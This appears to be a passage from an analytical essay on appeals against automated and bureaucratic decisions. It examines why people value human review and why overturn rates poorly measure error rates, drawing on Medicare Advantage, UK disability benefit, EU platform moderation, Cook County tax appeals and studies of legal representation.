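Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, studied people in a position closer to John's. They recruited 1,919 Americans who were looking for work, showed each eight pairs of hiring systems, and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied each feature of the systems, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

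| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI help | 27.2 |
| Human re-review available after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that applicants valued a re-review about as much at a 10% rate of wrongful rejection as at 30%, and the data rule out a change of more than about three percentage points. If applicants wanted an appeal in order to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that the results count against this simple explanation and fit with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. They also note that applicants may doubt that appeals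 work in a system full of errors, or may take the appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate.

Self-interest is an equally good explanation. A person who wants a job benefits from a second chance whether or not the first rejection was a mistake. An applicant with a weak CV might hope that another reader will be kinder, regardless of how many strong applicants the system turns away. This motive is instrumental, but it serves the applicant's interest in getting the job, which may have little to do with accuracy.

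Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people prefer human reviewers because they expect to influence them more easily, and so to have a better chance of a favourable outcome. Their online study offers some direct evidence for this motive. People with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued contact with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and helped make sure the reviewer understood.

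Being understood and having influence may feel the same to the person appealing, but they have very different effects on how well the case is decided. Knowing that the claimant spends afternoons in bed helps a reviewer judge her case, but liking her nephew does not. If an agency chose its reviewers by how fair claimants found them, it might end up with the ones who are easiest to sway. Choosing a language model this way carries the same risk, since a model that gives in to everyone would probably get excellent ratings.

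People may also trust a human to be more capable or better intentioned than a machine. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this with a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then ran an experiment with 223 participants. Participants thought a human working with an AI system was more able and more benevolent than an AI deciding alone. Those who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also thought the process was fairer. Whether the AI used fixed rules or probabilities had no clear effect of its own.

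These findings are not universal. Yurrita and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which adding a human to an automated process did not make it feel fairer. In both, the human only supervised, either checking every decision or stepping in when the system was unsure. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, told job seekers that the human would decide. A person with the final say may reassure people in a way that a supervisor does not. (Whether such people really do reverse the machine is a separate matter.)

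In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation decisions in a large online experiment. None of them made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made people feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants contested the decision itself, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, to automation, and to the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal about one post can hardly answer these broader objections, which may be part of why no form of appeal helped.

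Wang and colleagues asked people to choose a system before it had refused them anything, while Vaccaro and colleagues studied people contesting a decision that had gone against them. People may be glad to have an appeal available when they choose a system and still be disappointed when they use it, as real users of platform appeals often are. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Carolina Are examined the experiences of people in fields such as activism, sex work and sex education who tried to recover deleted posts and accounts. She found worrying loopholes in the automated appeals they had to use.

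### A hearing that changes nothing

If being heard can make a procedure feel fairer even when it doesn't affect the decision, an institution can offer people a hearing and ignore what they say. It would get fewer complaints without having to reconsider anything. The psychologist Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" in the title of a 2005 review for much this reason. The people most at risk are those whom the system has wrongly refused, because feeling heard may discourage them from taking the case further.

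Language models make such a hearing much easier to provide. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people accept an explanation more readily when it is specific or thorough. For most of the history of bureaucracy, a specific letter was fairly good evidence that somebody had read the file, because it was difficult to write one without reading it. A language model can now write a letter that mentions details of the claimant's life, such as afternoons spent in bed, after the agency has already settled the outcome.

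People may not be fooled by a hollow hearing. The frustration effect and the work of Avery and Quiñones both suggest that it can do an institution more harm than no hearing at all, so a company that relied on one might end up with angrier customers. Every appeal design that Vaccaro and colleagues tested failed, which also suggests that being able to contest a decision does not automatically calm people down.

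Research on fake controls gives the objection a little more support. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed. Some had a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were but instead put them in random order. An earlier experiment had found that a similar fake slider made people more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues found a much smaller effect, and only among people who used the slider. The analogy with appeals is loose, because the order of a feed matters little. The small effect also does not mean that people noticed the slider was fake.

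Other evidence suggests that people often don't look closely at whether a safeguard could work. Wang and colleagues included two arrangements in which a human made the final decision. In one, the AI made suggestions about applicants and a human decided. In the other, the AI screened applicants first and a human chose only among those who passed, so no one would see the applicants the AI had wrongly rejected. Job seekers were given descriptions of both arrangements, which is more than most claimants get. They preferred the one in which the human could see everyone, but only by three percentage points, and their preference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common.

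A claimant also sees little of the system that refuses her beyond one letter, which can read exactly the same whether her hearing was honest or a sham. In Folger's experiments, frustration appeared when people learned what their peers thought of the outcome. People who post videos for a living can compare their failed appeals, but disability claimants are much less likely to know anyone else who has appealed. Sham hearings may therefore be hardest to detect in cases like disability claims, where they would do the most damage.

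People may also keep using a system without accepting it. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. Someone who needs work may apply to an employer whose methods seem illegitimate, and someone who needs a benefit has even less choice.

Voice without influence can still have value. A claimant whose case fails on any reading of the facts may be better off for having told someone her story, and an agency can honestly tell her that its decision is final but that it wants her views to improve the rule. Lind and his colleagues were roughly that candid with their students. But it is wrong to call such an exercise an appeal. To find out whether it is really running appeals, an agency has to check how often they change its decisions and whether those changes were right,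 because claimants can report very high satisfaction even if no decision has ever been changed.

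## What do appeal records show about automated decisions?

Most institutions that hear many appeals publish how many they received and how many succeeded. Those counts give the *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. The *error rate* is the share of all decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone appealed. The two rates can differ greatly, so an agency with full appeal statistics may still have little idea how often its decisions are wrong.

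### Three records

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Their insurers require *prior authorisation*, or approval before treatment, for many expensive services. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, uses counts that the insurers send to the federal government.

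In England and Wales, the Department for Work and Pensions decides claims for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the department to reconsider and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. The official statistics in *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follow 3.6 million decisions through both steps.

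The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decisions about posts and accounts. They can complain to the platform, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for those complaints. They can also go to an independent out-of-court body, such as the one described in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

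| System and period | Refusals | Appealed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7%), in full or in part | 11.5% of refusals | 80.7% of appeals, in full or in part |
| PIP, initial decisions after an assessment, 2021 to 2025 | About 1.7 million of 3.6 million | 7% of all initial decisions | 65% of those a tribunal heard |
| Complaints to platforms in the EU, first two years of the Act | No total given | 165 million decisions | 30% of appeals |
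| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | No total given | 12,400 eligible disputes | 59% of those it could review |

More recent figures are similar or a little higher. The tribunal reversed 67% of the PIP decisions it heard between April and June 2026, according to the government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that adds up the largest platforms' own reports, found that 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025 led to reversals.

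The last column of the table combines results from very different reviewers. Medicare Advantage patients appeal to the insurer that refused them, so the 80.7% are cases in which the insurer reversed its own decision. The closest British equivalent is the department's own reconsideration, which changed the award in only 16% of completed cases. The tribunal then disagreed with the department in about two thirds of the cases it heard, although officials had already considered each of them twice.

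The British record also shows that the reversal rate depends heavily on the denominator. The tribunal reversed 65% of the decisions it heard, but those reversals were only 3% of all initial decisions. A campaigner and a minister could each quote an accurate figure, but neither figure is the share of decisions that were wrong.

### How much of this is automated?

The Medicare Advantage counts don't distinguish refusals made by software from those made by clinicians. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but the data it describes cover only the numbers of requests, decisions and appeals.

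PIP is mostly a human system. A health professional assesses the claimant and a case manager at the department makes the decision. The clearest exception is the automatic refusal of people who miss the deadline for returning their form, which is the simplest kind of algorithmic authority. These refusals are not among the 3.6 million decisions, which include only claims that reached an assessment, but they do appear in the separate figures for reconsiderations. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award jumped in July 2021, which the department attributes mainly to automatic refusals after it changed the time allowed for returning forms.

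Platforms are far more automated, though the degree varies by type of content. Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025, and automated systems accounted for 19.3 million of them (81%), according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Nearly 11 million of the removals were spam, almost all of it removed automatically. Without spam, the automated share falls to about 66%. The share was 94% for nudity, 49% for hateful conduct and 15% for bullying. Hate speech is the subject people most often bring to Appeals Centre Europe, so many of the Centre's cases probably began with a human decision.

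PIP is a useful comparison because human officials made the decisions, and the tribunal still reversed about two thirds of the ones it heard. An overturn rate that high is therefore not evidence that a machine made the refusals, or that it decided worse than people would have.

### Ten thousand refusals

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 refusals and 1,000 of them are wrong. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so assume that 20% of the wrongly refused appeal, compared with 1% of the rightly refused. Assume also that reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong refusals that reach them and 10% of the right ones.

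| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Successful appeals | 180 | 9 | 189 |
| Refusals that stand | 820 | 8,991 | 9,811 |

The agency reports that 189 of 290 appeals succeeded, an overturn rate of 65%. It gets 10% of its refusals wrong, but a newspaper might conclude from the overturn rate that it gets most of them wrong. Of the 1,000 wrong refusals, 820 still stand, so the agency would also be mistaken if it replied that it had corrected its mistakes.

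In general, let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong. Let *w* and *r* be the shares of wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal, and let *p* and *q* be the shares of those appeals that succeed. Then

overturn rate = [*e* × *w* × *p* + (1 − *e*) × *r* × *q*] ÷ [*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *r*]

The agency knows the overturn rate and the denominator, which is the share of refusals that people appealed. It doesn't know any of the five quantities on the right separately, and many combinations of them produce the same two published numbers.

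For instance, a second agency might also issue 10,000 refusals but get 6,900 of them wrong. Its claimants can't tell whether they have a good case, so the wrongly and rightly refused appeal at the same rate, 2.9%. That gives 200 appeals from the wrongly refused and 90 from the rightly refused, and the same reviewers would again grant 189 of the 290. The two agencies would publish identical statistics, although about 10% of the first agency's refusals are wrong, compared with about 69% of the second's.

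The Medicare Advantage record has the same gap. People appealed 11.5% of denials and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, so insurers reversed about 9% of all denials and confirmed about 2%. Because nobody appealed the other 88.5%, anywhere from 9% to 98% of all denials could have been wrong, even if every decision on appeal was correct.

People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials every year. If the earlier appeals had included nearly all the good cases, the reversal rate should have dropped as more people appealed. The consistently high rate suggests that many of the denials nobody appealed would also have been reversed on appeal, though the mix of patients and treatments may have changed over those five years.

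Overturn rates make poor targets as well as poor measurements. If the first agency persuaded twice as many of its wrongly refused claimants to appeal, it would correct another 180 mistakes, but its overturn rate would rise from 65% to 75% and it would look worse. If 5% of the rightly refused appealed rather than 1%, the overturn rate would fall to 35%, even though the agency had made just as many wrong refusals. Unfounded complaints may be lowering YouTube's rate in the same way. YouTube reversed only 9.6% of complaints in the second half of 2025, against 46.2% at TikTok, but it also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which reports both figures, calls the reversal rate the closest thing available to a "self-graded error rate", but it looks like a bad guide for comparing at least these two platforms.

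Appeals also miss most mistakes that favor the person affected, because people who receive a benefit by mistake don't appeal. Platforms are a partial exception, since users can complain about other people's posts. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 63% of the cases it reviewed where a post had stayed up, compared with 52% where the platform had removed one. A reviewer who heard only from people whose own posts had been removed would miss the cases where moderation was too lax.

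### Other reasons for a reversal

In the worked example, every refusal is simply right or wrong. In practice, a reviewer may see a different file from the one the first decision-maker saw. KFF notes that a successful Medicare Advantage appeal may mean that the insurer should have approved the original request, or that the request lacked a required document. The claimant described earlier wrote on her form that she could walk 60 metres, but her specialist later measured 30. The refusal was correct given what she wrote, but not given how far she could walk. Whether it counts as an error depends on whether one is judging the software or the whole system, including how it collects evidence.

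New evidence can change the overturn rate a good deal. In 2019, the British department began contacting PIP claimants during reconsideration, where appropriate, to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December, and *Personal Independence Payment* links the increase to the new approach. Officials probably found facts that claimants had not known to send, since the original decisions are unlikely to have become so much worse within a year. This is good evidence that an authority becomes more movable when it asks questions. It also suggests that officials might have been able to ask those questions before refusing anyone.

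Users can also win an appeal without a judgment on the merits. Platforms are supposed to send the disputed content to the out-of-court body, and if it doesn't arrive within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may make a *default decision* for the user. It made 7,378 of these in the year to March 2026, 72% of all its decisions. In the remaining cases, it reviewed the content and overturned 1,714 platform decisions while upholding 1,193. Users therefore won 88% of all decisions, but 59% of those in which the body reviewed the content.

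Even the 59% depends on what the platforms chose to send. Appeals Centre Europe had more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but received the content for fewer than 150. It overturned about 35% of those, a much lower rate than for posts. The reviewed cases can't show whether this is because most suspensions are justified or because platforms more readily supply evidence when it supports the suspension.

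By the blog post's count, out-of-court bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025. Similar defaults probably explain much of that figure. The Commission's figure for the first half, covering Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, was 52% of closed cases. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a German out-of-court body where Eder and Russo work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But when a case concerned restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights had to decide without full information 66% of the time, and it then found for the complainant in nearly every instance. When it did carry out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases. That rate is still high, but it covers only the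 disputes people bring, not moderation in general.

Institutions also reverse decisions before anyone rules on the appeal. The British department changed its decision in the claimant's favour in 19% of PIP appeals before the tribunal heard them. At User Rights, platforms reversed their decisions before a ruling in 35.8% of completed cases. One platform did so in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. This difference may reflect company policy as much as the quality of the complaints, since restoring a post can cost less than defending its removal.

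At the extreme, giving in becomes routine. Centene, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, denied 12.3% of requests in 2024 and reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed. Almost any appeal succeeds there, so the insurer is highly movable. But if those treatments were necessary all along, what mostly separated the patients who got them from those who didn't was whether somebody appealed. (Whether that somebody tends to be richer, better educated or better represented is a question about who appeals.)

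Winning an appeal does not always change anything either, because out-of-court decisions under the Digital Services Act are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that complainants to User Rights eventually got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. A high overturn rate does not make an authority movable if it carries on as before after losing appeals.

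None of these records distinguishes between appeals that supplied a fact, offered a better reason, or were merely better written. The records count a reversal prompted by a medical report the same way as one prompted by a relative's well-written letter. A high overturn rate therefore shows that appeals can succeed, but not whether they succeed on their merits.

### Looking at decisions that nobody appealed

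The obvious remedy is to re-examine decisions whether or not anyone complained. This need not take many reviews. In the example, carefully reviewing 400 randomly chosen refusals would estimate the 10% error rate to within about three percentage points.

Meta now publishes a similar figure, *enforcement precision*, which is the percentage of its removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) reports that it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram worldwide, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 187 of the 341 Facebook removals it reviewed, or 55%. These two figures are close to the ones in the invented example, and they are compatible for the same reason.

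The contrast is sharper at TikTok, where later checks confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions as correct, according to Global Dating Insights, yet the company reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it resolved in the EU in the second half of 2025. The two figures don't cover exactly the same decisions, and the first depends heavily on how TikTok chose which decisions to check. But no plausible adjustment would make the 46.2% reversal rate evidence that the software is wrong nearly half the time.

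These companies are judging their own decisions against their own rules. A platform's overall accuracy can also look high because its software is nearly always right about spam, even if it is often wrong about satire or slurs. Similarly, a three-month average can hide a week with many errors. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of the company's wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Automated systems tend to repeat the same mistake many times, and appeals reveal only the instances that somebody contests.

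Michigan's MiDAS, the unemployment system that Huq discusses, is the most instructive case because the state later re-examined past fraud determinations in bulk. About 34,000 fraud accusations, 85% of the system's flags, proved wrong. Because this figure did not depend on which of the accused had understood the notice, met the deadline or felt able to appeal, it is much closer to a true error rate than anything in the Medicare, PIP or platform records.

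Reviewers had to decide what counted as fraud, and they could make mistakes. The MiDAS error rate also covers only accusations, so it doesn't measure how much fraud the system missed. Huq reports that 44% of findings were wrong when staff took part, but this doesn't prove that people halved the error rate, because staff may have handled different kinds of claim. Still, none of these doubts comes close to excusing a system whose fraud accusations were wrong more than four times out of five.

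Individual appeals were the wrong remedy for an error rate that high. Each successful appeal would have cleared one person without stopping the process that produced the false finding. If only a small fraction of the accused had appealed, the state could have granted every appeal and still left tens of thousands of false findings in place.

### What people can prove

Some of the 820 people in the example who never got their refusals corrected may have known the agency was wrong but been too tired or ill to fight. Others may not have been able to tell. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that this inability to tell is widespread. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts, but she cannot check the calculation, compare her treatment with anyone else's or find out whether correcting her record would change the result.

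Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields including hiring, housing, health care, benefits and criminal justice. He coded how much access the challengers in each case had to evidence such as the system's inputs and outputs. He counted a case as successful if it ended in a judgment or injunction for the challengers, a regulator's finding against the defendant, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

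| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still running | Success rate among finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The gap is very large, but the second row contains only 11 finished cases (13 elsewhere in the paper). Most of the cases without access are still running. If all 17 of those succeeded and all 31 unfinished cases with access failed, the success rates would be close, at 64% without access and 72% with it. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the gap depends on a few results.

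The selection problem is also worse here than in the appeal records. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and defendants often settle once damaging documents come out. Stewart acknowledges both and says the pattern almost certainly reflects selection, not a simple causal effect. His method adds to the problem because he included regulators' actions that had produced consent decrees, sizeable settlements or formal findings, which are much the same outcomes he counts as success. In borderline cases, he also recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims stayed general. People with specific claims usually have better cases, so the coding partly measures the strength of the case. Stewart did all the coding alone, although when he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, the results mostly matched.

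The individual cases are more persuasive than the percentages. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. The agency could show this because it could compare outcomes across many people, which no single applicant could have done from a rejection letter. Eric Loomis had no such comparison when he challenged the use of a secret risk score in his sentencing in Wisconsin, and he lost in 2016. In the only case that succeeded without access to such data, public outcry and pressure from legislators, rather than evidence, led California to reverse mass lockouts from its unemployment system in 2021.

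Access to evidence did not guarantee success either. Six of the eight failures with access were claims against online platforms, and Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Detailed explanations did not make up for missing evidence. The organisation had given one in four of the finished cases without access, and all four challenges failed. Four cases prove very little, but a plausible reason is that an explanation gives people the institution's account of what happened, and they need evidence against that account to appeal on the facts.

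## Who appeals, and does skilled argument win?

Huq expects wealth and education to influence who appeals more than merit does. If he is right, the appeals process can be unfair before any reviewer, human or machine, reads an appeal. Some people with a good case never appeal, and others appeal but lose because they have nobody to argue their case well. These inequalities need different remedies, since a reviewer who is not swayed by eloquence still cannot help someone who never appeals.

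### Who asks

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, taxes property according to its estimated value. The county assessor's office estimates values with computer models, often without basic information such as a house's interior condition. Owners who think an estimate is too high can appeal to the assessor and to the Board of Review, a separate office that charges nothing and offers help with filing. School districts and other local bodies set the total they collect, so a lower bill for one owner generally means higher bills for the rest.

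The Cook County Treasurer's *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025) analyses more than 2 million appeals from 2021 to 2023. In the table, which covers homes only, the share of assessments reduced is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate.

| Median household income of neighbourhood | Assessments appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All assessments reduced on appeal | Rise in tax bills caused by appeals |
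|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11% | 38% | 4% | 9.8% |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 19% | 36% | 7% | 8.0% |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | 25% | 38% | 10% | 7.5% |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 35% | 40% | 14% | 6.4% |
| $150,000 or more | 46% | 44% | 20% | 5.2% |

Owners in the richest neighbourhoods were more than four times as likely to appeal as owners in the poorest, but once they appealed they were only about 14% more likely to win. If owners in the poorest neighbourhoods had appealed as often as those in the richest, with no change in their own success rate, they would have won reductions on about 17% of assessments instead of 4%. If they had matched the richest owners' success rate but appealed no more often, they would have won reductions on only about 5%.

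This calculation assumes that the extra appeals would have been as strong as the existing ones, which seems reasonable here. Researchers at the University of Chicago found that in 2023 the county still assessed cheaper homes at a higher percentage of their market value than expensive ones, though the gap was much smaller than in 2018. The people least likely to appeal therefore had stronger grounds for appeal on average. *How Rising Property Taxes Engender Regressive Taxation* (Chicago Policy Review, 2018) describes an earlier study of the county, which found that appeals usually lowered assessments only for more valuable properties.

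Part of the recent gap arose because many estimates in poorer areas fell when the assessor revalued Chicago in 2021, so owners there had less reason to appeal. But income and falling estimates don't explain everything, because owners in mostly white neighbourhoods appealed more than owners in mostly Black or Latino neighbourhoods with similar incomes. The Cook County Treasurer suggests several reasons, including a lack of time or internet access and a belief among owners that people like them have no clout. Lawyers also look for clients where houses are expensive, because they usually take a percentage of the tax saved.

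Some poor neighbourhoods did not fit the pattern. In Oakland, on Chicago's South Side, the median household income is below $28,000, yet owners appealed 46% of assessments in 2021, and condominium appeals there did well. Condominium associations often appeal for everyone in a building, so an individual owner doesn't need to know that the assessment is wrong or how to contest it.

Businesses gained the most. They appealed 64% of their assessments, compared with 27% for homeowners, and nearly half of them appealed every year. Their appeals cut their taxes by about $3.3 billion over three years and moved about $1.9 billion of that onto homeowners. Some of the reductions were probably right, even though the pattern looks like capture. Remote work had sharply reduced demand for offices in those years, as Axios' *Property taxes hit low-income areas hard* (2025) points out. Consultants hired by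 the county concluded that the assessor had overvalued Chicago's businesses as a whole, and that the Board of Review's reductions corrected the overall level but left the most valuable properties undervalued. In the southern suburbs, they found that the assessor had been about right and the board cut too far.

Fairer first estimates help people who never appeal. According to the Cook County Assessor's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025), changes to the initial valuations saved middle- and lower-income homeowners $1.9 billion between 2019 and 2024. This is an elected official's press release praising his own record, but the figure comes from Christopher Berry, a University of Chicago professor who had sharply criticized the old system.

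Who asks varies with gender as well as income. Li and Zafar (2023), in *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, used records from a large American public university and found that male students were 18.6% more likely than female students to have an instructor change a grade in their favour. That difference could reflect more requests, better requests or more lenient instructors, but surveys of students and instructors found that men asked more often. Li and Zafar then ran an experiment in which charm could not affect the outcome. Participants received imperfect information about their performance and could pay for a regrade. Men were willing to pay more, and differences in confidence, uncertainty about one's own ability and personality explained part of the gap.

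Li and Zafar report that men's greater readiness to ask for a regrade left them better off only when a regrade was cheap. When it was expensive, men were more likely than women to lose money by asking. A free appeal therefore favours people who ask on weak grounds, while a fee penalises some of them. But a fee can also deter people who are right but unsure, and an agency can't easily tell them from people who are unsure and wrong.

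### What a representative changes

Researchers usually test whether skilled argument wins by comparing people who have a lawyer or other representative with people who don't. This comparison is much less informative than it looks, because argument is only one of several ways a representative can affect the result.

A welfare adviser might turn away the claimant who can walk 60 metres because she falls outside the rule. If she then appealed alone and lost, her case would lower the success rate of people without advisers. If the adviser took her case, he might send her to the specialist who measures her at 30 metres, or think of the argument about the rule's purpose. He would also write a better letter than she would. Only the better letter is a matter of presentation, and an authority would be wrong to ignore the specialist's report or the argument because an adviser had supplied it.

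Representatives can even look harmful because of the cases they take. In Cook County, homeowners who filed their own appeals won 44.9% of the time, while those with a lawyer or tax representative won 37.7%. The unrepresented did better in every income band. These figures can't establish the Cook County Treasurer's inference that hiring somebody did not improve the odds. An earlier study cited by the same office suggested that lawyers go "fishing" for clients, many of whom have weak cases. A lawyer could improve the odds in every one of those cases and still lose more often than homeowners who appeal alone with stronger ones, such as a record that lists a bathroom the house doesn't have.

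Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, has provided something close to a test of this explanation. Consumers can complain to it free of charge, either directly or through a professional representative who usually takes a share of any compensation. In April 2025 it began charging representatives £250 a case, after ten free cases a year, and refunding £175 if it upheld the complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* reports what happened next. (The figures exclude disputes about commission on car loans.)

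| | Professional representatives | Consumers complaining directly |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, 2024/25 | 85,230 | 156,533 |
| Upheld, 2024/25 | 25% | 35% |
| Cases, 2025/26 | 7,117 | 178,215 |
| Upheld, first three quarters of 2025/26 | 37% | 30% |

Before the charge, representatives did ten percentage points worse than people who complained for themselves, and afterwards they did seven points better. Financial Ombudsman Service figures for 2023/24, on a slightly different basis, also put representatives behind, by seven points. After the charge, representatives mostly stopped sending in poor cases. The share of cases they abandoned fell from 19% in 2024/25 to 1%. They can hardly have been so unpersuasive before, or have become so much more persuasive within a year.

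The choice of cases may not explain the whole reversal. The ombudsman also introduced an online form that required representatives to supply the necessary information at the start, so their cases may have contained more facts. Many of the 2025/26 cases were still open when the service counted them. But the episode shows that a success rate is a poor measure of advocacy, because a fee was enough to make representation look like an advantage instead of a handicap.

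A charge that improves the cases reaching the ombudsman may also reduce the number of people who complain. The service concludes that the charge has not reduced access to justice, since direct complaints rose by 14%, but this seems too optimistic. Representatives brought about 78,000 fewer cases. Almost 27,000 of these were of the kind that they would have withdrawn or abandoned, and direct complaints rose by about 22,000, which leaves roughly 29,000 unaccounted for. Some must have been hopeless, and firms may have settled others. But representatives told the service that they had dropped lower-value cases, and a complaint about a small sum can be sound.

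### A trial with random offers

Assigning help at random removes the choice of cases. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, did this with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a well-regarded office where supervised law students represent people for free. The office had more requests than it could handle from people in the Boston area with appeals about unemployment benefits. The researchers randomly selected 78 of 207 callers to be offered help, and gave the other 129 callers the phone numbers of other services.

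Of those with an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of those without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers' preferred estimate of the effect ranges from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 9. The offer also slowed cases, which took about 53 days from the first interview to the decision with an offer and about 37 without one. Although the system exists to pay people quickly, many claimants whom the agency had wrongly refused therefore probably waited longer for their money.

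The trial measured the effect of being offered a representative. About 39% of the people without an offer found a representative elsewhere, and a few with an offer never used it. The researchers' estimate of the effect of actually having a representative ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which they call useless. The result therefore does not prove that representation made no difference, but it does make a large benefit from this office's offers unlikely.

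Greiner and Pattanayak think the callers may not have needed much help. Among people appealing against a refusal, callers who were not offered help won 65% of the time, compared with 47% across Massachusetts. The callers had to find the number, get through and explain the problem, so they may already have been organised and articulate, or had strong cases.

The hearings also left less for an advocate to do. An official had already collected the documents and questioned both sides. The judge then questioned each witness first, and the disputes were often simple enough to prepare within a few weeks. Some judges didn't read lawyers' written submissions until they had drafted a decision, because they feared confusing the lawyers' claims with the witnesses' testimony. This guarded against presentation effects, but it could also delay a judge's reading of a good legal argument.

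An earlier, non-randomized study of the same kind of hearing in the same region reported that having a representative raised a claimant's probability of winning by 19% to 24%. The two studies measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But Greiner and Pattanayak argue that the older design could not have given a trustworthy answer, because it included only cases that reached a hearing, and a representative may affect whether a case gets that far.

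They also mention seven studies in which young people with lawyers were more likely to end up in custody or away from home. This may be because judges appointed lawyers when they were already considering custody, since American law doesn't let a court lock up a juvenile for long unless the child has had a lawyer or waived the right to one.

### Where representation seems to matter most

The pattern in immigration courts is very different. In cases completed between the 2016 and 2025 fiscal years, judges ordered the removal of 78% of people without a lawyer and 27% of people with one, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026). But these figures include people who never made any argument because they didn't attend, and 93% of the people ordered removed in their absence had no lawyer. A lawyer might well have persuaded some of them to attend, but people who intend to fight their case are also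 more likely to look for a lawyer.

*Access to Counsel in Immigration Court* reports separately how often detained immigrants applied for asylum or some other relief from deportation and how often applicants succeeded. Of those with a lawyer, 32% applied, compared with 3% of those without. Among applicants, 49% with a lawyer succeeded, compared with 23% without. The difference was therefore much larger for applying (almost elevenfold) than for succeeding (about twofold). Combining the two rates, about 16 in every 100 detainees with a lawyer applied and succeeded, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 without.

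As in Cook County, most of the inequality arises before anyone judges an argument. Lawyers probably prefer clients who have some ground for relief, which would exaggerate both differences. But many detainees have no way of knowing that a form of relief exists, let alone that they qualify for it, unless a lawyer tells them. Their not knowing has nothing to do with the merits of their cases.

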